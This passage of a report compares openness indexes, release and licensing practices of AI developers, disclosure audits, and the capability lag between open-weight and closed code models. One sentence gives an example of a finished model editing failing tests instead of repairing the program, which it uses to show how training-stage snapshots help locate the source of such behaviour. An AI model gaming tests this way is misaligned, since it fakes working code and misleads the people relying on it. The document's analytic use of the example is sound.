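Some of the difference comes from the choice of model. OpenAI released gpt-oss with downloadable weights under Apache 2.0, so Artificial Analysis gives it all 6 availability points. Its overall score is therefore at least 33 out of 100, even with no points for its data. o3 is closed, and the European index leaves it out because OpenAI doesn't call it open.

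OpenAI's o3 scores 6 in Artificial Analysis's index and 35 in the other. At most 3 of the 35 points are for how OpenAI built the model. Most of the rest are for matters that Artificial Analysis ignores, such as testing for risks, explaining safeguards and publishing rules for users. OpenAI earned four of the five points for safeguards in the model and all five for safeguards in products built on it. These disclosures help a company decide whether to deploy o3, but they don't help anyone run it themselves, retrain it or search its training data.

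*MÖVE* gives gpt-oss a generous score for a similar reason, since it assesses documentation. Even the least transparent model scored 18 out of 42 (43%), and eight models tied for third place.

IBM beat DeepSeek by 95 to 32 in the Stanford index, but in the European Open Source AI Index DeepSeek R1 is 66th and IBM's Granite 71st. A gap of five places may be no more than a tie, but even a tie would be surprising given the Stanford scores. The two projects rated different Granite models, 3.3 and 4.0. IBM also wrote its own report for Stanford, whose index has indicators for energy use, customers and whistleblowers that the European index lacks. The European index gives credit for a peer-reviewed paper, and this may have helped R1, whose paper appeared in *Nature*. Neither ranking is wrong, but a buyer who saw only one would get the wrong idea of how IBM compares with DeepSeek.

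### Weights, statements and missing code models

All three indexes give their components equal weight, which is easy to explain but hard to justify. In the Stanford index, releasing the weights earns one point, and so does publishing an organisation chart. Writer came second in that index without releasing the weights of its flagship model. In the European index, a preprint and a peer-reviewed version of the same paper count as two dimensions, the same number as all the training data. Licences are only one of the 14 dimensions, so BLOOMZ ranks third even though the licence for its base model, BLOOM, restricts some uses.

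Models with equal totals can also have different strengths. On the lenient reading, StarCoder2 gets 15 points on Artificial Analysis' scale, with 5 for availability and 10 for transparency. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL also gets 15, with 6 for availability and 9 for transparency. A company that can't accept use restrictions should prefer Nemotron, while a researcher who wants to know exactly which files the model learned from should prefer StarCoder2. Neither could make that choice from the total of 83 alone. Artificial Analysis also publishes the component scores and doesn't claim that a higher total is always better.

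Reliance on developers' own statements is harder to fix. Outsiders can test whether weights download and whether training code runs, but they can't easily check how much computing power a company used or which data it left out. The Stanford team also gives points for some admissions of ignorance. If a company doesn't know its energy use because it rents computers, it can earn the point by saying so and naming the provider. This is reasonable for measuring candour, but a score of 95 doesn't mean outsiders have 95% of the information. Developers with time to fill in forms also have an advantage. Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the team scored considerably higher.

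Openness indexes cover specialised code models poorly. Artificial Analysis' specification has only one among its examples, Windsurf's SWE-1.5, which gets zero for access because it had no public API. The Stanford index has had none since it dropped BigCode, and its rule about companies also excludes Ai2 and the Swiss AI Initiative, whose models score highest on other indexes. The European index has a category for code, but the models listed there (StarCoder2, SantaCoder, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and CodeUp) all date from 2024 or earlier.

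This matters less than it once did, because programmers now mostly use general-purpose models, which the indexes do cover. But the indexes are sometimes slow to add new models. A month after Moonshot released the weights of K3, the European index still listed Kimi K2.5, in 82nd place.

The indexes' questions are also general-purpose. In 2024 BigCode earned a point on Stanford's index for its tools for searching its training data, but the 2025 list has no separate indicator for such tools. None of the three indexes has a separate component for the practice tasks and tests that developers use to train coding agents. A developer that published thousands of these tasks and tests would at best improve its score for post-training data, which Artificial Analysis would then average with its score for pre-training data.

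## How release practices differ between developers and change over time

A total score doesn't show which parts a developer publishes, so the table below lists them separately. Each of its 13 rows covers one developer and a recent model that people use for programming. "No" means the developer has announced no such release.

| Developer and model | Weights | Licence | Pre-training data | Post-training data | Training code |
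|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | No | Terms of service | No | No | No |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | No | Terms of service | No | No | No |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes | Moonshot's own | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek, V4-Pro | Yes | MIT | No | No | No |
| Alibaba, Qwen3.8-27B | Yes | Apache 2.0 | No | No | No |
| Zhipu, GLM-5.3-Flash | Yes | MIT | No | No | No |
| Mistral, Large 4 | Yes | Mistral's own | No | No | No |
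| Amazon, Ergo | Yes | Amazon's own | No | No | No |
| Meta, Muse Spark Open | Yes | Meta's own | No | No | No |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 | Yes | NVIDIA's own | Much of it | Much of it | Yes |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Yes | Apache 2.0 | Described | Described | Yes |
| Ai2, Olmo 3 | Yes | Apache 2.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus 1.5 | Yes | Apache 2.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Seven of the 13 developers in the table publish weights but no data or training code. A permissive licence doesn't guarantee further disclosure. DeepSeek and Zhipu let anyone host these models but disclose as little about their data as Moonshot and Mistral, which restrict hosting. No developer publishes its data while withholding the weights.

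When NVIDIA announced Nemotron 3 in December 2025, it said it would release all the training data it had the right to redistribute. Outsiders therefore get much of the data but can't reproduce the training exactly. IBM's row describes the Granite model that earned its record score in the Stanford index, and release practices for newer Granite models may differ.

Amazon (2026) calls Ergo a "fully open-weights model", which is easy to misread as "fully open". The 1 December announcement covers speed, cost and test scores but doesn't identify the training data. Amazon also gave Ergo its own licence, "amazon-ergo-open-weight-license". The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) warns businesses of licence tradeoffs, so they shouldn't assume that Ergo's licence works like the MIT licence.

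Mistral, a French company, discloses about as little. When it previewed Large 4 in October, it said that a significant share of the training data was multilingual and covered more than 160 languages. Three weeks later, when it published the weights, it advertised "clear lineage from inception to release". Customers can't verify that claim because they can't see the training data. The European Open Source AI Index also found no training data or training code for the previous model, Mistral Large 3.

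### What the Apertus 1.5 release contains

A full release now involves many more files than StarCoder's did, because models go through more stages. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) lists what the Swiss AI Initiative published. The initiative, led by two technical universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre, trained Apertus 1.0 from scratch on 15 trillion tokens in 2025. For version 1.5, it continued pre-training both sizes, with about 4 trillion more tokens for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2 trillion for the 70-billion-parameter model. Anyone who wants to retrace version 1.5 therefore needs both releases.

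- The weights include the two finished models, the base models, and a separate version after each main stage of post-training. Snapshots from within the stages are available too.
- The code fills 14 repositories. They cover pre-training, the tokenizer, data preparation, each kind of post-training and the tests.
- The data includes a list of every training dataset, with its version and licence, and the finished collection of worked examples. The team also published a pool of rated answers, the preference pairs it built from them, and four datasets it had curated itself.
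- A charter states the principles that the team trained the models to follow. Few developers treat this as part of openness, but Xu, Turki and colleagues count "open values" alongside weights, data, code and recipes.

Model versions from each training stage are especially useful for understanding how a model learned a behavior. If a programmer notices that the finished model edits failing tests instead of repairing the program, a researcher could give the same task to the base model, the version trained on worked examples and the version after reinforcement learning. If the behavior first appears in the last of these, the researcher knows to examine the data and code used for reinforcement learning. Most open-weight developers publish only the finished model or, at most, the base model as well.

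Anyone who downloads the models from Hugging Face must first accept an acceptable-use policy, which also gives the team a way to send updates to people who deploy them. But the Apache 2.0 licence allows any use and lets people pass the weights on. Someone who gets the weights from another user's copy would never be asked to accept the policy, so it probably works more as a request than as a restriction.

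Openness also limited the team's training data. The team used only openly available data, excluded material under restrictive licences, and removed pages whose owners had since opted out of crawling. Xu, Turki and colleagues concede that fully open models still trail open-weight ones in capability, though data restrictions are only one possible reason. Size is another, since Moonshot's K3.1 Pro has 40 times as many parameters as the larger Apertus model.

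### Keeping the best model back, or releasing it later

Several developers don't fit into one row because their release terms vary by model or by user. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss but sells only access to its leading models. Alibaba uses a permissive licence for Qwen3.8-27B and a restrictive one for the larger Qwen3.8-Max. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, published the weights of Command A in March 2025 for free non-commercial use, such as research, and required companies to pay for commercial use.

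Other developers sell access first and publish the weights later.

| Model | Developer first offered it | Weights published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 5 August 2026 | 15 October | 71 days |
| Mistral Large 4 | 6 October 2026 | 29 October | 23 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 23 October 2026 | 4 November | 12 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 16 July 2026 | 27 July | 11 days |
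| Ergo (Amazon) | 1 December 2026 | 1 December | None |

A delay makes the developer the only seller for a time, but Mistral also used the delay to work on the model. It gave security companies, selected partners and government authorities a less restricted version so that they could look for dangerous behaviour. The public also got better weights than it would have on 6 October, because Mistral continued reinforcement learning for three weeks and raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, from 28% to 41%.

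However, customers had to choose without knowing the terms. Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) pointed out that the preview announcement repeatedly called the model open-weight, while Mistral's documentation listed both the weights and the licence as "coming soon". Mistral now lists Large 4 under a licence called "Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight", although a hosting company could reasonably have expected the Apache 2.0 licence used for Mistral Large 3.

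KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) describes the model's licence as a modified MIT licence with one large exception. A company that sells access to hosted models, or has an affiliate that does, needs a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use, though internal use stays free. Unlike Moonshot's K3 licence, Mistral's has no revenue threshold, so this requirement applies to even the smallest host. Other companies may build the model into their own products without asking, as long as customers don't get "meaningful control over the inputs". The licence doesn't define that phrase, so it is unclear whether the permission covers a coding assistant, whose users can type whatever they like.

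Mistral tightened its licence from one flagship to the next, as Moonshot did between K2 and K3. MiniMax relaxed its terms for M3, and DeepSeek has kept the MIT licence. Apache 2.0 still covers the copies of Mistral Large 3 that users already have, but a company that plans to move to each new version can't assume the old licence will apply.

### Meta's departure and return

Mozilla wrote in September 2026 that "a major US lab returned to open weights" during the summer. It did not name the lab, which is almost certainly Meta.

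Meta had published the weights of its Llama models since 2023. In April 2026 it launched a new model, Muse Spark, without publishing its weights. According to *Life After Llama*, this worried developers, many of whom had built projects on Llama. They could keep using their existing Llama weights but had no successor to move to.

On 5 August Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2, also as a closed model. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) reports that five days later Meta published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under Apache 2.0 and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Five days is little time to change a release plan, so Meta had probably made the decision before the closed launch.

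Meta kept the promise on 15 October, when it released Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as the promised model. The return was only partial, though:

- Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the licence as having "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. Others presumably have to pay or negotiate.
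- Meta gave the open version extra safety training. It is therefore not exactly the model that customers had been using since August, and tests of one may not hold for the other.
- PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, added tools for training the model further. They help people adapt Muse Spark Open but don't show how Meta made it.
- Three days earlier, Meta had released a more capable model, Muse Wonder. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) counts Muse Spark Open as only the second open-weight model in the series, after Glimmer, so Wonder must have been closed.

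Within about six months, Meta moved from publishing its flagship model's weights to withholding them, and then to publishing those of its second-best model. Patience reports that Meta also set up an independent board structure to govern model releases. This structure could make the policy more stable, but it could also give Meta a formal way to stop releasing weights again.

### Stated reasons and commercial interests

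Developers who publish weights usually present it as a benefit to users or the public. Amazon writes that customers told it open weights "put them in control", because they can run a model on their own hardware and adapt it to their data. Mistral emphasises sovereignty, meaning that European governments and companies shouldn't depend on foreign providers, and adds that a security team could lose access to a closed model during an attack. According to Fortune (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in an essay that a handful of companies shouldn't control powerful AI and that the United States needs open models to compete with China's.

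These reasons may be sincere, and some are plainly correct. For example, a hospital that can't send its code to a provider benefits from Ergo. But publishing a model also helps each of these companies sell its other products or services.

Amazon offers Ergo through Bedrock, its service for renting AI models. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that a fast mode on Amazon's own new chips produces 2,200 tokens per second, compared with just over 400 for the standard service. Downloading the weights doesn't give users access to those chips. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), so many customers will rent it rather than run it on their own hardware, and Amazon is an obvious choice of provider.

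Mistral sells hosting in Europe and a service called Forge that lets companies train models on their own data. Customers can start from Large 4 and pay for help adapting it. Large 4's licence protects the hosting business by preventing rivals from selling the model without permission. Patience considers Meta's open models "a distribution strategy for hardware the company does not control". Meta does not make laptops or phones, but a free model that runs on them gives it a presence there.

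NVIDIA can publish data as well because it sells processors, and a company that uses NVIDIA's datasets to train a competing model will probably do so on NVIDIA's chips. Ai2 is a non-profit and the Swiss AI Initiative is a public project, so neither has a model business to protect. Xu, Turki and colleagues say the Swiss project aims to reduce dependence on a few providers and to train engineers and researchers, and both aims require people to see how the model was made.

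In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for giving no details of the model's architecture, hardware or training data. The safety argument is much stronger for withholding weights, which people can misuse directly, than for withholding a list of training sources, while competition explains secrecy about both.

How developers make money explains most of the differences in the table, but such explanations are easy to find afterwards, and DeepSeek doesn't fit this one well. It sells API access, as Moonshot does, yet lets anyone host V4-Pro for free. This may be because its founder believes rivals can't match its costs. If so, DeepSeek would have a motive to change its licence once rivals could match them.

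### Whether disclosure lasts from one release to the next

Developers can also become more secretive without changing their licences, by writing less about how they trained each new model. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026), an audit from October 2026, checked for this by assessing 41 releases from 17 model families against 24 yes-or-no indicators from the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. The indicators cover only pre-training. Seven concern how the developer acquired data, three how it processed the data, and five the data's properties, such as size and languages. Four concern computing power and three the training methods. The last two cover which other models the developer relied on and how far the training data overlaps with the tests.

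The 27 open-weight releases met 5.19 indicators on average, and the 14 that Islam and Zaman class as open source or reproducible met 16.07. The highest score among the open-weight releases was 10 and the lowest in the second group was 14, so the groups don't overlap. Islam and Zaman acknowledge that part of this difference is circular, because a release had to offer its training code and substantial access to its data to enter the second group, and some indicators cover the same things.

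The comparisons within families are more informative. Ten of the families had at least two releases, which gave 24 pairs of neighbouring ones.

| Family | Scores out of 24, oldest release first |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 |
| Falcon (TII) | 10, 4, 7, 6 |
| Gemma (Google) | 5, 5, 4 |
| Llama (Meta) | 10, 6, 8 |
| Mistral | 1, 1, 3 |
| Phi (Microsoft) | 5, 9, 7, 3 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 5, 3, 3, 5 |
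| K2 (LLM360, unrelated to Kimi) | 17, 15 |
| Marin | 16, 16 |
| OLMo (Ai2) | 15, 17, 17 |

The score fell in 11 pairs, rose in 6 and stayed the same in 7. Across all pairs, releases lost 38 indicators and gained 28. This is only weak evidence of a general decline, because a split at least as uneven as 11 to 6 would occur about one time in three if each of the 17 changes were equally likely to be a rise or a fall. DeepSeek accounts for three of the falls and shows the clearest decline in the table. The audit supports the more modest conclusion that developers don't reliably disclose as much about a new model as they did about the last one.

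What a developer discloses can also change while its total score stays the same. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but only 14 of the indicators they met were the same. For OLMo 3, Ai2 newly met the requirements on web crawling, hardware and the mix of subject areas in the data, but no longer met those on the computing used for the final training run, who provided the computing and which other models it had depended on. The OLMo 3 disclosures were therefore more useful for studying the contents of the data but less useful for estimating the cost of training. Llama 3.1 scored two points more than Llama 2, even though Meta no longer met the requirements on the languages in the data or its use of data from users.

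Ai2 or Meta could lose a point without having withdrawn a document or having anything to hide, because Islam and Zaman counted an earlier description only if the developer explicitly said that it still applied to the new model. They also assessed all releases as they stood in 2026, so older models had more time to accumulate documentation. Both choices could make newer releases look worse than they were at release.

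Some gaps were nearly universal. Developers adequately disclosed how much data they had used for 37 of the 41 releases. They adequately described the data's languages for only two releases and its subject areas for only three. No open-weight developer released its training code. None of the 41 releases met the indicator on overlap with tests, although some developers had reported overlap for a few selected tests. None met the indicator on outsiders' access to the data either, which is surprising for a group that includes Ai2 and the Swiss AI Initiative. When no release met an indicator, the requirement may therefore have been demanding, and outsiders may still have been able to learn something.

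The audit's largest limitation for code models is its scope. Islam and Zaman left out specialised models such as StarCoder2, and their sample includes nothing from Moonshot, Zhipu, NVIDIA, IBM or Amazon. They also ignored post-training, which now accounts for much of a coding agent's skill, so a developer could score well on all 24 indicators without mentioning any practice tasks.

The releases were also not scored independently. A language model, GPT-5.6, extracted the evidence and proposed the first scores. Both authors then checked every entry, but they did so one after the other and could see the earlier decisions, so they could easily miss the same mistake. It also meant that, unlike the Stanford team with its index, they couldn't calculate how often they would have agreed. Most open-weight scores are between 3 and 8, so one or two mistakes could turn a fall into a rise. The gap between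 the two groups is far too large for such errors to explain.

Islam and Zaman recommend that developers state with each release which earlier descriptions still apply and which have changed. This would take almost no effort and reveal no secrets. Moonshot came close when it described K3.1 Pro as K3 with more post-training, because readers then know that anything it disclosed about K3's pre-training should still apply to K3.1 Pro.

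## How far open-weight code models trail closed ones

A programmer who wants to run a model on their own machines usually has to accept one weaker than the best closed model. Capability lag measures this gap as the time between a closed model reaching some level of performance and an open-weight model matching it.

### Calculating the lag

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses a simple formula:

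lag = D − T

D is the day an open-weight model came out, and T is the first day any closed model had an equal or higher score on the same scale.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applies this method to Kimi K3.1 Pro. The scale is the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026 to compare models over time. K3.1 Pro scored 337. The first closed model to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September, counting back from Raschka's figures. The lag depends on where the count stops:

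| The count stops when | Date in 2026 | Days since Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot launched the API | 23 October | 52 |
| Moonshot published the weights | 4 November | 64 |
| Raschka made the comparison | 3 December | 93 |

The lag is 52 days for someone willing to use Moonshot's API and 64 days for someone who needs the weights. The 93-day figure, which Raschka rounds to three months, is the age of the performance level that the best open-weight model offered on 3 December. That age grows by a day every day until someone publishes better weights, so a lag measured at release slightly understates how far open-weight models trail.

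A developer also adds to its own lag when it sells access to a model before releasing the weights. Meta sold Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model for 71 days before publishing its weights, so its lag could hardly be shorter than that, however good the model was in August.

Small differences in score can change the measured lag a lot, because closed models improve in jumps. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks into one scale, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5, came out 153 days earlier, so the lag is five months. If K2.6 had scored two points lower, the comparison would have been with GPT-5, which scores 150.0 and came out in August 2025, and the lag would have been over eight months. Epoch's uncertainty range for K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, so the lag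 of a single model is only a rough estimate.

### General estimates

Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its index. An earlier version put the lag at three months and about 7 points. The increase may not mean the gap has widened, because Epoch has since revised the scale. The earlier version described 7 points as similar to the distance between o3 and GPT-5, but current scores put those two models less than 3 points apart.

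Mozilla gets 4.4 months from data by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. METR times skilled people on each task, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In Mozilla's fit, this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. In 4.4 months it therefore grows by a factor of

2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74,

so the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one. Claude Opus 4.6 had a length of about 12 hours, which would put an open-weight model at roughly 7. Mozilla concluded in September that either kind of model "does the job" on tasks under eight hours. That is too generous, since a model working at this limit fails half the time.

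Hugging Face's fall 2026 report puts the gap at two to five months. The range comes from a combined leaderboard called AI World, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI*, 2026).

| Estimate | Lag | Based on | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | 3 months | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | The best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 |
| Epoch AI | 4 months | Epoch Capabilities Index | The average since January 2026 |
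| Mozilla | 4.4 months | METR's task lengths | A fitted trend, September 2026 |
| Hugging Face, reported by 凤凰网 | 2 to 5 months | AI World leaderboard | A range for leading open models |

These estimates agree fairly well. Raschka's is the lowest of the three single figures, but it describes the gap on one day, a month after a strong release, while an average also includes weeks when nothing new has come out.

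The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests and gets longer lags. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December 2025. yaroslavvb matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4 and got a lag of 3.4 months. They disagree more about DeepSeek V4 Pro, for which yaroslavvb calculated a lag of 2.2 months and CAISI about eight.

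These figures are for the best open-weight model from any country, which is currently Chinese. Some companies and government agencies can't use Chinese models. According to Raschka, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, matched Claude Fable 5 when it came out on 1 December, which put it 175 days behind closed models. These organizations therefore face a lag of almost six months.

### Results on coding tests

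Open-weight models have caught up most in coding, at least on widely used tests. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, a blog post from the AI company Doubleword, repeated the lag calculation for 18 measures published by Artificial Analysis. By mid-2026, the lag on the coding index had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most of the other measures had grown moderately.

The analysis firm SemiAnalysis found a longer lag for agents in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). The paper averaged results on four tests of software engineering, command-line work, web research and a simulated banking job, then measured how long an open model took to pass a given closed one. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six.

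The gap varies widely between individual coding tests. 凤凰网 reports that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were one point behind Claude Fable 5 and five behind the leader on DeepSWE, where all models used the same agent software. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran two newer tests in October, and CAISI ran an old one and a private one in July.

| Test | Task | Best open-weight result | Best result of any model | Source |
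|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | 67% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 67% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | Artificial Analysis |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 69% (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3) | 74% | 凤凰网 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported bugs | 75% (GLM-5.2) | 90% (Mythos Preview) | CAISI |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real projects | 28% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) | 46% (Claude Opus 5.5) | Artificial Analysis |
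| PortBench | Rewriting a tool in another language | 44% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 80% (Mythos Preview) | CAISI |

Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every closed model on Terminal-Bench. But it can't have scored above 28% on FrontierCode, because none of the models Artificial Analysis counted as open-weight did, and it was counted among them even before Moonshot published the weights. FrontierCode's tasks are private, and an answer counts only if the project's maintainers would merge it, which is a higher standard than passing some tests. A company that wants to put an agent's changes straight into its product should probably give FrontierCode more weight. If programmers will review and correct everything, the gap on FrontierCode matters less, and price may matter more. GLM-5.3 cost an average of $3.99 per DeepSWE task, compared with $13.41 for Fable 5.

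Cloutier and colleagues' own preference shows the limits of composite scores. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on theirs, but they still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because of the products Anthropic has built around it.

### Why the estimates differ

The measured gap depends on which tests go into the average. K3.1 Pro trailed the leading closed model by 3 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index until Artificial Analysis revised the index in October, and by 12 points on the new version. Private tasks or hidden answers make up 60% of the new index, so the wider gap could mean that open-weight developers had tuned their models to the old tests. But the revision also changed the subjects tested. The gap was widest on a test of scientific research and one of expert knowledge and reasoning, and programmers may not need either ability.

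Developers also choose which test results to publish. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks with Kimi K3. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 counted 19 on which K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 12 on which it beat Fable 5. A selective reader could use these results to argue that K3 was ahead of the frontier or behind it.

CAISI's results are better evidence of tuning, because they compare a public and a private test within software engineering. GPT-5.5 led GLM-5.2 by 6 points on the public SWE-bench Verified and by 36 on PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published. Scores on SWE-bench Verified are closer to the maximum, which leaves less room for a gap, but this explains only part of the difference. GPT-5.5's odds of success were 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public test and 5 times on the private one. The tasks also differ, and GLM-5.2 may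 be worse at rewriting whole programs than at fixing bugs.

Developers can tune a model to a benchmark without contamination, which is the presence of test questions or answers in the training data. Cloutier and colleagues point out that developers can build practice environments that closely resemble a public benchmark. A model trained on them does get better at those tasks, but its score then predicts its performance on other work less well. Closed developers can do this too, so it distorts the measured lag only if open-weight developers do it more, or if closed developers also train on more varied practice material.

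Training on closed models' outputs, known as distillation, could have a similar effect. A developer can use a closed model's solutions to common programming tasks to teach its own model to produce similar ones, without teaching it skills that those solutions don't cover. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for K3's weak results on building software exploits. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a longer lag for cybersecurity in general than Epoch's overall average. If the distillation explanation is right, a short lag on common coding tests could hide a longer one on unusual work. Open-weight developers would also depend partly on closed models for their progress, and might slow down if they lost access to them.

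Estimates based on release dates understate how far open models trail the strongest models that closed developers have, because some of those models are unreleased. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Cloutier and colleagues write that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. For Anthropic's Mythos, they assume that training ended in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the release of Fable 5. Counting from then would make the lag for Amazon's Ergo 289 days instead of 175. But Amazon also needed time between training and release, so a fair comparison would move both dates back. The difference doesn't affect customers, who can't use unreleased models.

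The measured lag also depends on model settings. Users of leading models can choose how much reasoning to pay for, and lag calculations normally use the highest scores. On the revised Artificial Analysis index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at maximum effort but 35 at low effort, which cost a tenth as much. The open-weight K3.1 Pro scored 46, so someone who can afford Opus only at low effort would do better with K3.1 Pro. CAISI tested the closed models with some of their safeguards turned off to measure their full capability, so its scores may be higher than an ordinary customer would get.

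### Whether the gap is closing

Cloutier and colleagues think that open models catch up about twice as fast in each new period. After OpenAI introduced reasoning models with o1-preview in September 2024, DeepSeek took 8.5 months to match it, while Moonshot took 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5. But this speedup depends on treating Opus 4.5 as the first model of the current period. GPT-5.2 came out less than three weeks later and did better on their tests, and open models took six months to catch up with it.

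Dborin shows that the trend on a single index can mislead. A straight line through the lags on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index reached zero around 3 December 2026, hence the joking prediction in Dborin's title. But the average lag across all 18 measures had stayed just under five months throughout. On 3 December, the lag was 93 days by Raschka's count.

It would be the same mistake to extrapolate from Mozilla's fit, in which task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but the history gives little reason to expect this. yaroslavvb's lags peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and then mostly fell to between 2 and 3.5 months, but each new closed model widens the gap again.

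### Fully open models

Every lag above is for a model whose developer published the weights but not the training data. Fully open models are further behind, as the Apertus team concedes. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) names EleutherAI, Ai2, Hugging Face and the Marin project as developers that also publish data and code, but includes none of their models in a timeline of key open-weight releases.

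In May 2023, BigCode's StarCoder matched the version of Codex on OpenAI's API. OpenAI had opened that API in August 2021, so a rough estimate of the lag for code models is up to 21 months, depending on when OpenAI added that version. OpenAI had already released GPT-4 by May 2023.

Size accounts for some of the difference. At the end of November 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro, a set of five models, with training code, logs and intermediate snapshots. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*, the largest has 2.7 billion parameters, about a thousandth as many as K3.1 Pro. A model that small is unlikely to compete with K3.1 Pro, however much its developer publishes.

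Data restrictions probably account for some of the gap too, since BigCode's early test models did worse when trained only on permissively licensed code. Separating this effect from that of size would require training two large models on the same budget, one with only publishable data and one without that limit.

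## What outsiders can test at each level of access

Estimates of the gap between open and closed models rest on benchmark scores, and outsiders can check some models' scores much more thoroughly than others'. With API access, they can measure a system's outputs. With the weights, they can also repeat a measurement on the same model and examine its internals, but they need the training data to find out whether the model saw the benchmark answers during training.

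### Testing a system that can change

Outsiders can prove that a closed model is able to do something, such as repair a difficult bug, by running the code it returns over an API and checking that it works. They don't need the model's weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* accepts closed models for this purpose and for studying how existing products affect their users, but considers them unsuitable for most other research.

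The provider of a closed model can change it between tests. When OpenAI replaced its March 2023 releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones in June, scores on a test of recognising prime numbers shifted by as much as 60%. Both of those GPT-3.5 versions are no longer available, so nobody can repeat the test on them. Dated version names help, but customers have to trust that the model behind each name hasn't changed. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) cites evidence that OpenAI's models may change even within one version.

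Outsiders also can't tell which part of a closed system produced an answer. The provider may add hidden instructions to the request, search the web or filter the output. This matters little to a company choosing a coding tool, since it is buying the whole system. But a researcher who wants to know whether a new training method improved the model can't separate the method's effect from that of the surrounding software.

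An API returns little information about a model's probabilities. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model is more likely to build a database query safely or unsafely. Through an API, they can generate many completions and count how many match a safe version and an unsafe one, but most may match neither. With full access to the model's probabilities, they could score both versions directly, even if the model would rarely write them. Asking the model which version it would choose is no substitute, because its answer may not match its probabilities.

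### What the weights add

Downloaded weights stay the same, so two laboratories can run the same test on the same model years apart. They still need to record the hardware, the software and any compression, since all of these can alter results. Someone who uses an open-weight model through a hosting company has less control over these conditions.

Downloadable weights also let evaluators test a model privately, without the developer knowing that a test took place. An evaluator who uses an API has to send secret test questions to the provider and trust it not to train on them. The provider could in principle also recognise the evaluator's account and treat it differently.

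The largest models need hardware that few researchers have. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and a European counterpart partly solve this by giving researchers free access to the internal states of widely used open-weight models on shared machines.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* reaches these conclusions about each kind of research:

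| Aim | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a system can do a task | Enough | Enough |
| Produce solutions that people can verify | Enough | Enough |
| Measure a model's performance | Only if the version stays fixed | Enough |
| Compare models | Only if researchers can also separate the model from the rest of the system | Enough |
| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only if the provider also returns more information | Enough |
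| Explain behaviour from internal workings | Not enough | Sometimes enough, but may also need data or training code |

### Searching the training data for answers

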